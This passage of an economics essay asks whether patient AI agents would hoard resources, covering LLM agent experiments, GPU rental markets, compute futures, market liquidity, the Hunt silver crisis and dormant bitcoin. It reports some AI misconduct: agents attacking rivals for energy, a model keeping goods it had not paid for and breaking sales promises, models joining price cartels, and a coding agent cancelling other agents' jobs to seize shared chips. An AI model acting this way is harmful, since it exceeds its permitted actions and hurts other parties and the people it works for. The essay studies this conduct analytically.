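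Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. None of the Claude models attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. The averages and their spread imply six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one.

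Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct learned from human writing. They may be partly right, but the instructions also told the agents that they would die without energy and that they could kill others to get it. If one sentence about a game removes most of the attacks, we can't attribute them to a fixed preference for resources, much less to patience.

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) varied the goal directly. Five agents used energy for every word they generated, with larger models using more, and regained it by answering exam questions. An agent with no energy stopped until another gave it some. The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 30 rounds per run.

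In the main version, agents told to maximize their own energy never gave any away. When told to maximize the group's total, one agent spent 29% of its actions on gifts, mostly to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. These gifts were wasteful because those models used more energy than they earned, and some donors ran out too. Only the agents' goal differed between the two versions; their patience was the same.

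In another version, large models used no more energy per word than small ones. No agent ran out of energy or gave any away, even for the good of the group, since a gift between two running agents does not raise the group's total. Some agents earned more than two and a half times the energy they spent. They finished with large unused stocks, but they had nothing to buy and had been told to collect energy.

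Agents may also keep what they have because they have little reason to trade. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents in a world without production talked to each other and managed shared supplies, but made no substantial transfers.

*Survival Games* (2025) comes closer to modeling an exhaustible resource. Its characters, two humans and a robot, each start with the same amount of food, and no more arrives. They eat every day and can give food away or take it from each other. But the game tests generosity better than it tests whether patience leads to hoarding, because an agent that keeps food may only want to eat tomorrow, and there is no market where it could sell food now and buy some back later.

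### Reserves against being stopped

An agent that must stop when its resources run out has a reason to hold reserves even if it is not very patient. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects the agent's choices. The agent has a budget that grows with each gain and shrinks with each loss. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and gets no further rewards. It tries to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of steps, without discounting later rewards.

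The rule has two opposite effects. An agent with many steps ahead may avoid a gamble with a good average return, because if the gamble failed, it would also lose everything it could have earned later. But an agent with a small budget can't lose more than it has, so it may take a gamble that is bad on average.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the second effect with an assistant that has one answer left. Its budget is the user's satisfaction, which stands at 10. A moderate answer adds 10 with 90% probability and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with 95% probability and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5, so the moderate answer is better for the user. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so its own average gain is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, and it gives the detailed answer.

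Always choosing the action with the highest average reward is provably optimal when the budget is large enough. A reserve therefore protects the agent from being stopped and improves its choices for the people it works for.

In a simpler example, an agent uses 10 units a day to run, and each day it earns either 20 or nothing with equal probability. It has a 69% chance of running out within five days if it starts with 10 units, but only about a 3% chance if it starts with 50. So even an agent that cares only about those five days should want the larger reserve.

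It would have no reason to want 5,000 units, though, because with 60 the risk over the five days is already zero. The motive leads to a buffer, which has to be larger if the agent looks further ahead. An agent that could borrow during a bad week would need a smaller buffer, or none. Observers who saw an agent build a buffer like this could easily mistake its caution for patience.

### Fish, voting and restraint

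GovSim, a 2024 experiment by Piatti and others that several groups have since adapted, gives language-model agents a shared resource that renews itself, such as fish in a lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version in which the lake holds up to 100 units and each agent secretly decides how much to take. Whatever is left doubles before the next round, up to 100 units. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 units, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

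The agents catch 650 units in total if they leave 50 every round and take everything in the last, compared with 100 if they empty the lake immediately. A single owner would earn a return of 100% a round on the fish left in the lake, and so should leave half of them at almost any discount rate.

Sharing the lake makes this harder. If five agents normally take 10 each, one of them could take 60 and leave nothing. If it expects the others to keep taking 10, it should hold back unless it discounts at more than about 17% a round. But if it expects them to empty the lake, it has no reason to hold back, however patient it is.

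According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original GovSim sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to work out the long-term effects of their catch. In a similar 2025 experiment, Willis and others found that agents did better when they explicitly considered future consequences. These results point to poor foresight more than to impatience. The agents in *Theory of Scene*, for example, are instructed to catch as much as possible over the long run.

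These results also concern conservation, not hoarding. An agent that leaves fish in the lake lets them reproduce, so everyone has more to catch later, whereas a hoarder who leaves ore in the ground adds nothing to the stock.

Agents could also try to secure a resource by getting rid of rivals. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and vote on rules for it, which they write as short computer programs. In the harshest versions, the fish cannot feed all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would remove a member but almost never passed them, even when the rules would have saved the group.

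### A town whose agents kept their money

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) provides the clearest case of agents holding on to a resource. Its simulation of part of Pokhara, a city in Nepal, had 100 agents that worked, bought food and in some cases ran businesses. The paper reports 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

In nine of the runs, 20 agents chosen at random each received 5,000 rupees. About 13 simulated days later, these agents still had 96.7% of the money. Their spending suggests they used about 4% of it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Human households spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

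When Regmi and colleagues made tourists arrive 12 times as often, business revenue rose more than fourfold, but wages hardly moved and owners changed only about 0.3% of their menu prices. In a typical run, the agents used their tools about 28,000 times and set a price only about 18 times. A patient owner might well save a windfall, but would also have had at least as much reason as an impatient one to try higher prices while the town was full. The agents probably kept the money because nothing prompted them to spend it.

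Switching from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured and cut the typical agent's wealth by 23%. Deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect on the economy, but this comparison used only six pairs of runs. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but they did not test this, so we can't tell how much of the saving a small change in the instructions would remove.

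After two weeks, only 21% of agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, compared with 45% in four runs that lasted 12 weeks. Someone who watched for only two weeks could have concluded that the same agents would stay rich indefinitely.

### Vending machines and real businesses

Andon Labs, a research group, has tested how well language models run businesses. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), each model ran a simulated vending machine business five times. Its score included cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock, so buying a case of drinks for $20 did not change the score.

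In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and is told that only its bank balance after a year will count, so a $20 case left over on the last day is now a $20 loss. GPT-6 Astra ended with about $15,500 on average, the highest score on the leaderboard. The score measures business skill. Because the agents were in effect told to turn their stock into cash by a fixed date, we couldn't conclude that an agent that avoided stockpiling was impatient.

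Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes six solo runs of each model and four games in which the three competed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to take off sale. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered price cartels about thirty times but never proposed or joined one.

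The cartels are a closer example of withholding than the misappropriated goods, because GPT-6 Sol wanted to sell those goods. But market power gave the models a reason to restrict sales, as it does for oil exporters, even if they had no interest in what happened after their year ended.

Andon Labs has since tested models on real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where three models each started five small online companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every company began with $1,000 and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89 per company on average. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $200 per company.

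A short deadline, rather than hoarding, may explain why Astra's companies kept more than 90% of their money. Few advertisements earn back their cost within 77 hours, so an agent ranked by profit over that period does well to spend very little. A patient owner might have spent much more to win customers who would return for years.

### Testing the mine owner's choice

Nobody can yet observe how a language-model agent manages a stock of resources over several decades. A simulated year is a poor substitute for a real one because the agent does not have to wait for it. The agent only reads that the time has passed and writes its next message.

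Researchers could still test whether patience leads agents to withhold resources. They could ask agents whether to sell ore now or in 30 years, telling some to act for an owner who discounts at 1% a year and others for one who discounts at 10%. Half of each group would also be able to put the proceeds in a safe account that pays 5% a year and borrow at the same rate. If the agents reason as Fisher expected, the patient group should hold more ore than the impatient group only when saving and borrowing are unavailable. If the patient group holds more in both cases, the agents may have misunderstood the choice or may associate patience with keeping things.

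Such a test would measure how agents follow instructions about patience. This may be more relevant than what they prefer without instructions, because a company that deploys an agent will probably tell it what to maximize and by when. The experiments so far suggest that these instructions make a large difference, but they don't rule out the possibility that a future agent with its own long-term goals would ignore them.

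A single, unconfirmed report from June 2026 describes a coding agent that cancelled other agents' jobs to free the computer chips they shared. If the report is accurate, the agent freed the chips for immediate use, so this would be an example of taking resources but not of storing them.

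## Computing capacity, which cannot be stored

An AI agent needs computing time more directly than it needs metal or oil, because it runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of computing time cannot be saved for later.

### What an idle chip costs

Nvidia's H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 in an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a chip rented out all year brings in about $24,000 before electricity and upkeep. An owner who leaves it idle gives up this income and gets nothing later in return, so the loss is the same whether the owner discounts at 1% or 10%.

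Chips also lose value as better ones appear. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour, and for over $8 when demand peaked around 2023. A fall from $4.70 to $2.74 over roughly three years averages about 17% a year.

This fall in rents would make waiting a bad idea even if chip time could be stored. Suppose an H100 could run for only five years, so an idle year now would give its owner an extra year of use five years from now. If rents kept falling by 17% a year, that extra year would bring in about $9,500 instead of $24,000. Even an owner with a discount rate of zero should use the chip now. By contrast, under the Hotelling rule and a 5% interest rate, ore with a scarcity rent of $24,000 today would have a rent of about $30,600 in five years.

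A patient agent that wants computing time in the future should therefore save money instead of chips. Today, $24,000 rents an H100 for a year. If the agent instead lends that money at 5% for five years, and rents fall as in the example, it can then rent an H100 for more than three years.

Rents do sometimes rise. The investor Tunguz reported in 2026 that the rent on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. An owner who expects such a rise still gains nothing by leaving chips idle. The owner does better to rent them out on short leases and charge more when the leases end.

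### Why companies reserve more than they use

Companies nevertheless pay for chips they leave idle, partly because they fear a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares the search for chips in early 2026 to booking seats on the last flight out, with high prices and almost nothing available. Tunguz quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying the company was giving up some projects because it lacked computing power.

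A company that expects such a shortage may reserve chips as a precaution. Suppose it has a 30% chance of needing one more H100 next month, and would lose $15 of business for every hour without it. The expected loss is $4.50 an hour, while a reservation costs $2.74 an hour. The company should reserve the chip as an option, even though it will probably not need it. Its discount rate hardly affects this decision, because everything happens within a month.

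Being able to resell unused hours makes reserving more attractive. Without resale, the company in the example should reserve the chip if it has at least an 18% chance of needing it. If it can resell unused hours for $2, a 6% chance is enough. A resale market can therefore lead companies to reserve more chips while leaving fewer of them idle.

Long contracts have a similar effect. According to Tunguz, CoreWeave, which rents out chips, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A developer that needs many chips for one training run may have to pay for them long after the run ends.

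A company might also reserve chips to keep them from a rival. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle would cost about $2.4 billion a year in rent, and the plan would work only if the rival couldn't find chips elsewhere. A very rich company might still pay this to release a model a few months before its rival. A patient company would find the plan more attractive if the benefit took many years to arrive, but an impatient company could have the same motive.

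### Developers with chips to spare

By late 2026, some companies had reserved too much computing capacity. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (3 December) reports this, citing brokers who arrange such deals. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) gives more detail. One broker said that a well-known AI startup had begun reselling spare capacity, although it earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Another expected AI companies to rent out their chips whenever they were not training new models.

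We would expect this from owners of something that perishes. The startup had no obvious need for quick cash, but an unused chip would have earned it nothing. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few brokers, who earn their living from such deals and do not name the companies.

Large companies have also reportedly adjusted how much they rent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote on 30 November that the AI developer Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. A few days later, McKay wrote that Anthropic had recently taken over spare capacity from SpaceX's AI unit, presumably at a large discount. The two accounts may concern different leases. In both, companies changed who used the chips or what they paid for them, rather than storing chips for later.

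The evidence on GPU rents is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, The Information reported that rents for some long leases fell 30% to 40% within a few weeks. But Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that GPU rents had risen over the year. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) found that GPU rents also rose in November, while the average price customers paid to use AI models fell 39%.

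One possible explanation is that the price of a long lease depends on the rents people expect over the next few years. If they expect a surplus of chips next year, long leases can become cheaper while chips are still scarce today. The measures also differ. In the week when H100s rented for $2.74 in transactions, the typical advertised rate was $3.53.

Some sellers may also leave chips idle rather than lower their prices. The research firm TrendForce reported that smaller providers cut their rental prices in 2025 while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept theirs largely unchanged. If this left the larger companies with unused chips, they were in a sense withholding capacity. But they would have been protecting the prices they charged other customers, and they could not have sold the unused hours later.

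None of these reports is about AI agents that own or lease chips, but such agents would have the same reasons to resell their spare hours. If a rule let agents rent chips but not sublet them, those hours would go to waste even if the agents had no wish to hoard.

### Futures on chip rents

Some companies were struggling to find chips while others had too many. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November that startups that lease and resell computing capacity were finding it harder to get enough, so some had begun to buy chips. A better market could presumably have matched some of these startups with companies that had spare chips.

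SnipVote's *AI compute is the new oil* (2026) lists an article that *The Economist* ran on 22 October 2026 under the headline "AI compute is the new oil–and needs a new market". Computing capacity is like oil in that both are essential to an industry and have prices that can swing widely. But oil can be left underground or kept in a tank until it is needed, while computing capacity cannot be stored.

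Companies rent most chips through private contracts. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) explains that two companies may pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it. CME Group, an exchange that lists crude oil and corn futures, therefore planned to start trading futures on chip rents. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. Each contract would cover one month's rent of an H100 or a B200, a Blackwell chip, and would pay out in cash based on an index from the data company Silicon Data. A data centre could sell futures to secure its income, and a developer could buy them to limit its costs.

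The launch did not happen on 5 October as planned. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) that the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had extended its review to 9 November. Because rents come from private deals, the CFTC wanted to know how representative the index would be and whether a large supplier or buyer could manipulate it.

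CME's chief executive had already complained about the long review in August, because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). In late October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By then the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions about such contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

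Futures on computing time would work differently from futures on metal. If traders could store H100 hours for free, and the interest rate was 5%, the price for delivery in a year could not stay above $2.88, because traders would buy hours at $2.74 today and keep them to sell at the higher price. But even a patient trader can't save today's hours for a shortage next year, so the price for delivery in a year could be $1.50 or $5, depending on how many chips and customers people expect.

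A patient agent could use these futures to fix the cost of its future computing without owning chips. But the contracts would pay money, not chip time, so an agent that feared nobody would rent to it at any price would still have a reason to reserve or buy chips.

### Inputs that can be kept

Some inputs to computing can be kept much longer than computing time itself. The exhaustible-resource model fits some of them much better than others.

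| Input | What the owner loses by leaving it unused for a year | How well the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | All of it | Not at all |
| GPUs | A year of use, and value as newer chips appear | Badly, since factories make more |
| Memory chips | Some value if newer kinds appear | Only roughly, during a shortage |
| Land with a grid connection | A year of income, but not the site | Partly, since new connections are scarce but use does not exhaust them |
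| The right to a yearly supply of electricity | That year's supply, apart from what batteries can hold | Badly |
| Gas or uranium in the ground | Nothing physical | Fairly well, with the same complications as oil |
| Metals | Nothing physical, if storage is good | Best for ore in the ground |

GPUs last for years but are poor things to stockpile. TrendForce notes that Nvidia releases a new chip design every two years. In a later post, Tunguz reported that the gap in rent between the B200 and the older H200 had widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour. High rents also attract more supply. According to Latent Space, an owner who rented out H100s at $4.70 an hour could recover their cost in under 18 months, which drew in even larger investments.

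Memory chips are more like refined metal in a warehouse, because their owner can sell the same chips later. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists a daily price index for one type of memory among the company's products, so a speculator can at least follow the market. But manufacturers can make more memory, so a speculator who bought it before a shortage would want to sell before new factories opened, and that wouldn't take much patience.

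Land with a grid connection is probably the most tempting of these inputs to hoard. *The New Standard Oil* (Blakeley, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be 30% to 40% short of the electricity they need by 2028. A company might keep an empty site so that it can expand later or to stop a rival from expanding there. But if the site's value is rising, the owner gets that gain with or without a data centre on it, so leaving it empty only gives up the income, as with farmland.

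Waiting can still make sense if building now would commit the site to the wrong equipment. Blakeley reports that Nvidia's next systems, due in 2027, will have 30 times the throughput per megawatt. An owner with a limited power supply might leave part of a site empty for a few months instead of filling it with chips that would soon need replacing. Both patient and impatient owners would have this reason to delay.

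Restrictions on building could make existing sites more valuable. McKay notes that a growing number of Democrats have proposed limits on where companies can put data centres, a pause in construction, or both. A long pause would bring the supply of sites closer to a fixed stock. It would also make each operating site more profitable, so owners would lose more by leaving one empty.

If better chips will let a unit of gas power 30 times as much computing next year, a patient agent that wants as much computing as possible should prefer to burn the gas then, like the civilizations that wait for a colder universe. But like the mine owner who can lend, an agent that can trade could sell its gas now and buy gas or computing time later. It has no special reason to keep the gas itself unless it doubts that anyone will sell to it later.

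## Silver, bitcoin and the effect of long holding on market liquidity

A patient agent can sell a resource today and buy it back later only if someone will sell it then at a reasonable price. This depends on market liquidity, which is how quickly and cheaply people can buy or sell without moving the price much. Owners who hold for decades may reduce liquidity for everyone else, which would give other agents a reason to hoard too. But patient traders can also make a market more liquid, because they are willing to post an offer and wait.

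### How to measure liquidity

Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers. *Order Choice and Information in Limit Order Markets* (Roşu, 2011) explains the two main ways to trade. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and usually waits in the book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available.

Suppose sellers of a metal offer one unit each at 101, 102, 103 and so on, while buyers bid for one unit each at 99, 98, 97 and so on. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the lowest offer and the highest bid, here 2. The market's depth is the quantity that buyers and sellers are offering to trade near the current price. Someone who needs three units at once pays 101, 102 and 103, which raises the lowest remaining offer from 101 to 104. This rise of 3 is the order's price impact.

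The last measure is how fast new offers fill the gap. In data from the Chinese stock market, *Limit-order book resiliency after effective market orders* (2016) found that depth recovered within about 20 updates of the best prices.

*Market Liquidity*, by Amihud, Mendelson and Pedersen, reports that the average cost of trading American stocks rose from 0.33% of their value in the third quarter of 2007 to 0.94% in the last quarter of 2008. Shareholders' patience can hardly have changed much in 15 months, so patience is only one influence on liquidity.

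### When owners stop selling

If 60 of 100 units are never for sale, an order for 2 units is 5% of the tradable stock instead of 2%. The effect on the price depends on which owners have left the market.

Suppose 100 owners have one unit each. The first would sell at 100.10, the next at 100.20, and so on up to 110. An order for 2 units raises the price to 100.20. If 60 owners picked at random decide never to sell, the remaining offers are about 0.25 apart, and the same order raises the price to about 100.50. But if those 60 are the owners who wanted the highest prices, the order still raises the price only to 100.20. Their absence matters only to a buyer who wants more than 40 units, because the other 60 are no longer for sale at any price.

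Refusing today's price therefore affects the market differently from refusing every price. An owner who would sell at 105 but not at 100 still limits how far a large buy order can push up the price, while an owner who would not sell at any price does not.

### How patient traders narrow the spread

Foucault, Kadan and Kandel (2005) modelled a market in which patient traders lose less per minute of waiting than impatient ones. Buyers and sellers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, and each wants to trade one unit. Each trader chooses between a market order and a limit order. A limit order must improve on the best existing offer and can't be cancelled. Outside traders are always willing to buy at a low price and sell at a high one.

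When the spread is narrow, a limit order gains too little to be worth the wait, so everyone uses market orders. At wider spreads, patient traders post limit orders and impatient ones accept them. *Patience and Impatience of Traders* (Lerner, 2012) describes the patient traders as gaining at the expense of the impatient. But without the patient traders' offers, the impatient would have to accept the outsiders' worse prices.

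Only certain spreads occur in the model. If we number them from the narrowest, a limit order that creates spread number h waits on average

T(h) = (1/λ) × (1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(h−1))),

where ρ is the number of patient traders for each impatient one. The table assumes that one trader arrives per minute.

| Share of traders who are patient | Wait at the second-narrowest spread | Wait at the third-narrowest | Time saved by the better offer |
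|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| One half | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Two thirds | 5 minutes | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |

When more traders are patient, fewer accept offers and more compete to post them, so each offer waits longer. If waiting costs a patient trader 1 cent a minute, making the better offer saves half a cent when one third of traders are patient and 8 cents when two thirds are. Patient traders therefore give up more on price to trade sooner, and the spread narrows faster after a large order.

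This result concerns how many traders are patient, not how patient each one is. If waiting cost only a tenth of a cent a minute, the better offer would save at most 0.8 cents, and by the same formula traders would narrow the spread in smaller steps. But they would be willing to post offers at narrower spreads. Roşu also reports that the spread recovers more slowly in a faster market, because limit orders are accepted sooner and traders need to compete less. AI agents that trade often and hardly mind waiting could therefore make trading cheaper in calm periods but slow the market's recovery from a shock.

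The model's restrictions on limit orders don't seem essential. In Roşu's 2009 model, traders can change or cancel their offers at any time, and it is still mostly patient traders who post offers and impatient ones who accept them. *How much market making does a market need?* (2016) finds, in another simple model, that adding market makers, who both buy and sell, narrows the spread and can eventually close it.

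All these traders want to trade, but someone who intends to keep metal for 30 years and posts no offer adds nothing to the order book, however patient they are. The effect of patient agents on liquidity therefore depends mainly on whether they post offers to sell.

### Why long-term investors buy what is hard to sell

Illiquidity can also cause long holding. Amihud and Mendelson (1986), in *Liquidity and Stock Returns*, point out that a longer holding period spreads the cost of trading over more years. A 1% trading cost comes to 1% a year for someone who holds for one year and 0.05% a year for someone who holds for twenty.

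Suppose one asset returns 5% a year but costs 1% to trade, while another returns 4.5% and costs nothing to trade. An investor who holds for one year earns only 4% on the first asset, so the second is better. An investor who holds for twenty years spreads the trading cost over that time and earns about 4.95% a year on the first asset, which makes it the better choice. Long-term investors therefore tend to hold the assets that cost more to trade.

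Small trading costs can lower an asset's price a great deal. Amihud and colleagues consider an asset that pays $4 a year forever. At an interest rate of 4%, it is worth $100 if trading is free. If its owners trade it once a year at a cost of $0.50, the price falls by $12.50 to $87.50. Someone who plans to keep it for decades can buy at the lower price and avoid most of the trading costs.

*Transactions costs and holding periods for common stocks* (Atkins and Dyl) found strong evidence of this sorting in American stocks, especially on Nasdaq. *Liquidity and Asset Pricing* (Næs and Ødegaard) used the actual holding periods of every investor in one stock market over ten years. It found that liquidity influenced how long individual investors held shares, but that holding periods were not related to returns, so the link from patience to prices is less certain.

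We therefore can't conclude that patient owners made an asset illiquid just because they hold most of it, though they may make it less liquid. Roşu describes an early model in which the spread is larger where people trade less often, so a market might lose short-term traders as long-term owners move in. But patient agents would be good customers for someone who needs to sell remote land, because they mind its illiquidity less than other buyers.

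### Silver in 1979 and 1980

The best-known modern attempt to accumulate a metal involved the Hunts, a Texas oil family. According to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, family members and related entities increased their position to more than 195 million ounces of silver by the end of 1979. Reported American stocks were about 340 million ounces, and estimated world stocks were 1.3 billion. About half of this position was in futures contracts, so the Hunts did not yet own all of that silver.

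| Date | Price per ounce | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 1979 | Below $10 | The Hunts already own a lot of silver |
| 31 December 1979 | $34.45 | Their position exceeds 195 million ounces |
| 17 January 1980 | Over $50 | The price peaks |
| 27 March 1980 | $10.80 | The Hunts can't meet their brokers' demands for cash |
| December 1989 | $5.64 | One of the Hunt brothers settles the regulator's manipulation charges |

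The stock available for delivery shrank much more than the world stock. Berkovitz (2010), in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, told an American regulator that the Hunts and another group of traders owned more than half of the deliverable silver in warehouses licensed by the New York exchange COMEX. Their futures for March 1980 alone equaled 122% of the silver in those warehouses. If everyone had demanded delivery, sellers would have had to find silver elsewhere or buy it from the same two groups.

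The market became much less liquid. The SEC reports that the average daily price swing rose from about 1.2% in August 1979 to 9% in January 1980, while trading volume fell substantially. *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a timeline of the crisis, notes that small traders had left by mid-January. The rapid rise in the price and changes in the exchange's rules probably caused part of the loss of liquidity, so we can't attribute all of it to the Hunts' holdings.

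A high price should also draw out silver that was not for sale before, such as coins and cutlery, and anyone trying to corner the metal has to keep buying this extra supply. But it takes time to reach the market. In early January 1980, as Berkovitz recounts, COMEX noted that the deliverable supply had not yet responded to the higher price. By the middle of the month, according to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, refining charges had risen from 10 cents to $4 an ounce, possibly because refiners could not keep up with the scrap.

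COMEX limited the size of positions on 7 January, and on 21 January it allowed traders only to close existing ones. In The New American's *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, Herbert Hunt blames the exchanges for the collapse. He argues that higher deposits kept small buyers out while the limits forced large holders to sell, leaving him "a seller without buyers". He had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is partly convincing, because a rule that keeps new buyers out makes a market thinner just when large owners need to sell.

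The Hunts had made themselves vulnerable by borrowing. At the end of 1979, a $30,000 deposit controlled a futures contract on more than $170,000 of silver, and they had also borrowed against their bullion. When the price fell, they owed their brokers cash every day. The Christian Science Monitor's *Silver's new tarnish could cool inflation* describes these demands and the fear that the brokerage house Bache would fail. According to the SEC, Merrill Lynch began selling Hunt positions on the morning of 27 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* reports that the crash apparently cost the Hunts more than $1 billion.

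The Hunts could not wait, however patient they were, because they had debts. An owner without debts could have kept the silver, but keeping it would not have helped much. The December 1989 price given by the Los Angeles Times (1989) was lower than the price before the Hunts' buying spree, even before adjusting for a decade of inflation.

### Bitcoin that has not moved for years

Owners of silver can leave it in a vault without anyone knowing, but bitcoin's public ledger shows when each coin last moved. Bitcoin's software also caps supply at 21 million coins and fixes how fast new ones appear. A higher price therefore can't increase production, as it can with a metal, so any extra coins buyers want have to come from existing owners.

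Fidelity Digital Assets, an investment firm that analyses the ledger, estimated in June 2025 that about 17% of existing bitcoin had not moved for at least ten years. If all of those coins were permanently off the market, any order would be about 20% larger relative to the remaining stock. The effect is modest compared with the example in which 60 of 100 units disappear.

The 17% figure is also an uncertain measure of patience. Some owners have lost the passwords to their coins or died without passing them on. Others may be waiting for a higher price. Coins can also change hands without moving on the ledger, because an exchange that holds coins for its customers may record their trades only in its own accounts. But an owner who moves coins to a new address of their own makes them look newly traded.

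Long-dormant coins sometimes return to the market. In July 2025, the financial firm Galaxy Digital announced that it had sold more than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $9 billion, for an investor from the currency's early years. Miners then took about six months to produce that many coins. The price fell by a few percent around the time of the sale and recovered within days. One sale in a strong market is limited evidence, but it suggests that an owner without urgent debts can sell a large stock with much less disruption than the Hunts caused.

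The ledger doesn't record the prices at which owners of dormant coins would sell, though those prices would be a better guide to liquidity than the age of the coins. If many owners would sell after a 20% rise, their sales would limit price increases, but if most have lost their passwords, their coins can't return to the market at any price. A correlation between dormancy and volatility would be hard to interpret for another reason, since owners may hold on because the price is unstable.

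### What AI agents may do to trading costs

Economists who study AI agents mostly expect trading to become cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents will cut the cost of finding sellers, comparing offers, negotiating and writing contracts. This could help owners of goods that rarely change hands. If an agent can contact thousands of possible buyers for an unusual machine, its owner can sell it at a smaller discount.

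They also expect agents to bargain for longer. A person wants to finish a negotiation and do something else, whereas an agent mainly needs computing power to keep going. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday home in summer 2027 and talk to many owners at once.

More persistence doesn't necessarily lead to more trade. Hadfield and Koh note that people often gain by sending a representative who is less desperate for a deal than they are. With AI agents, both sides could do this, perhaps so aggressively that they destroy some of the gains from trade. Suppose a seller would accept 90 and a buyer would pay 110. If each tells their agent to get at least 15 of the 20 between those prices, the seller's agent won't accept less than 105 and the buyer's won't pay more than 95. Both agents may wait indefinitely, and an observer could mistake the seller's waiting for hoarding.

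Offers that take little effort to make can also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of employers flooded with customized job applications, which makes it harder to find the right person. They suggest that platforms may charge for posts or requests, as the internet company Cloudflare lets websites charge AI agents that collect their pages. In a commodity market, a small fee per message would discourage agents from sending millions of meaningless offers. Too high a fee would also discourage the standing offers that make the market liquid.

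Sellers may respond to better-informed buyers by making their prices harder to compare, so lower search costs may not bring equally large savings. Agents may also make the same kinds of mistakes as each other. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' buying errors have little effect on prices if markets are large and the errors are independent. But if many agents share the same bias, prices can stop reflecting what people want.

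### Equal budgets and auctions

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people with better agents would get better deals, and that this would happen far more often because agents trade so quickly. They also fear a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. They propose designing separate markets for agents, partly insulated from the human economy and perhaps with their own currency.

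One proposal by Tomašev and colleagues builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's auction. Each user gets the same amount of currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if no user would prefer another's purchases and unspent currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid better or get more use from what it buys. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent.

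They suggest issuing new currency regularly, but patient users could save theirs and later outbid the others. Suppose ten users each get 100 credits a month, and unspent credits carry over. Nine users spend everything each month, while the tenth saves for a year. In the twelfth month, the saver has 1,200 credits and the others have 900 between them, so the saver can outbid all of them combined. This is not clearly unfair, because the saver went without for eleven months and the others could have done the same. But it could leave the other nine without computing power in a month when they badly need it.

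If credits expired, nobody could save enough to do this. But users also couldn't save for large projects, and might spend their leftover credits each month on things they hardly need. Letting users save up to, say, three months' credits would be a reasonable compromise.

### Position limits

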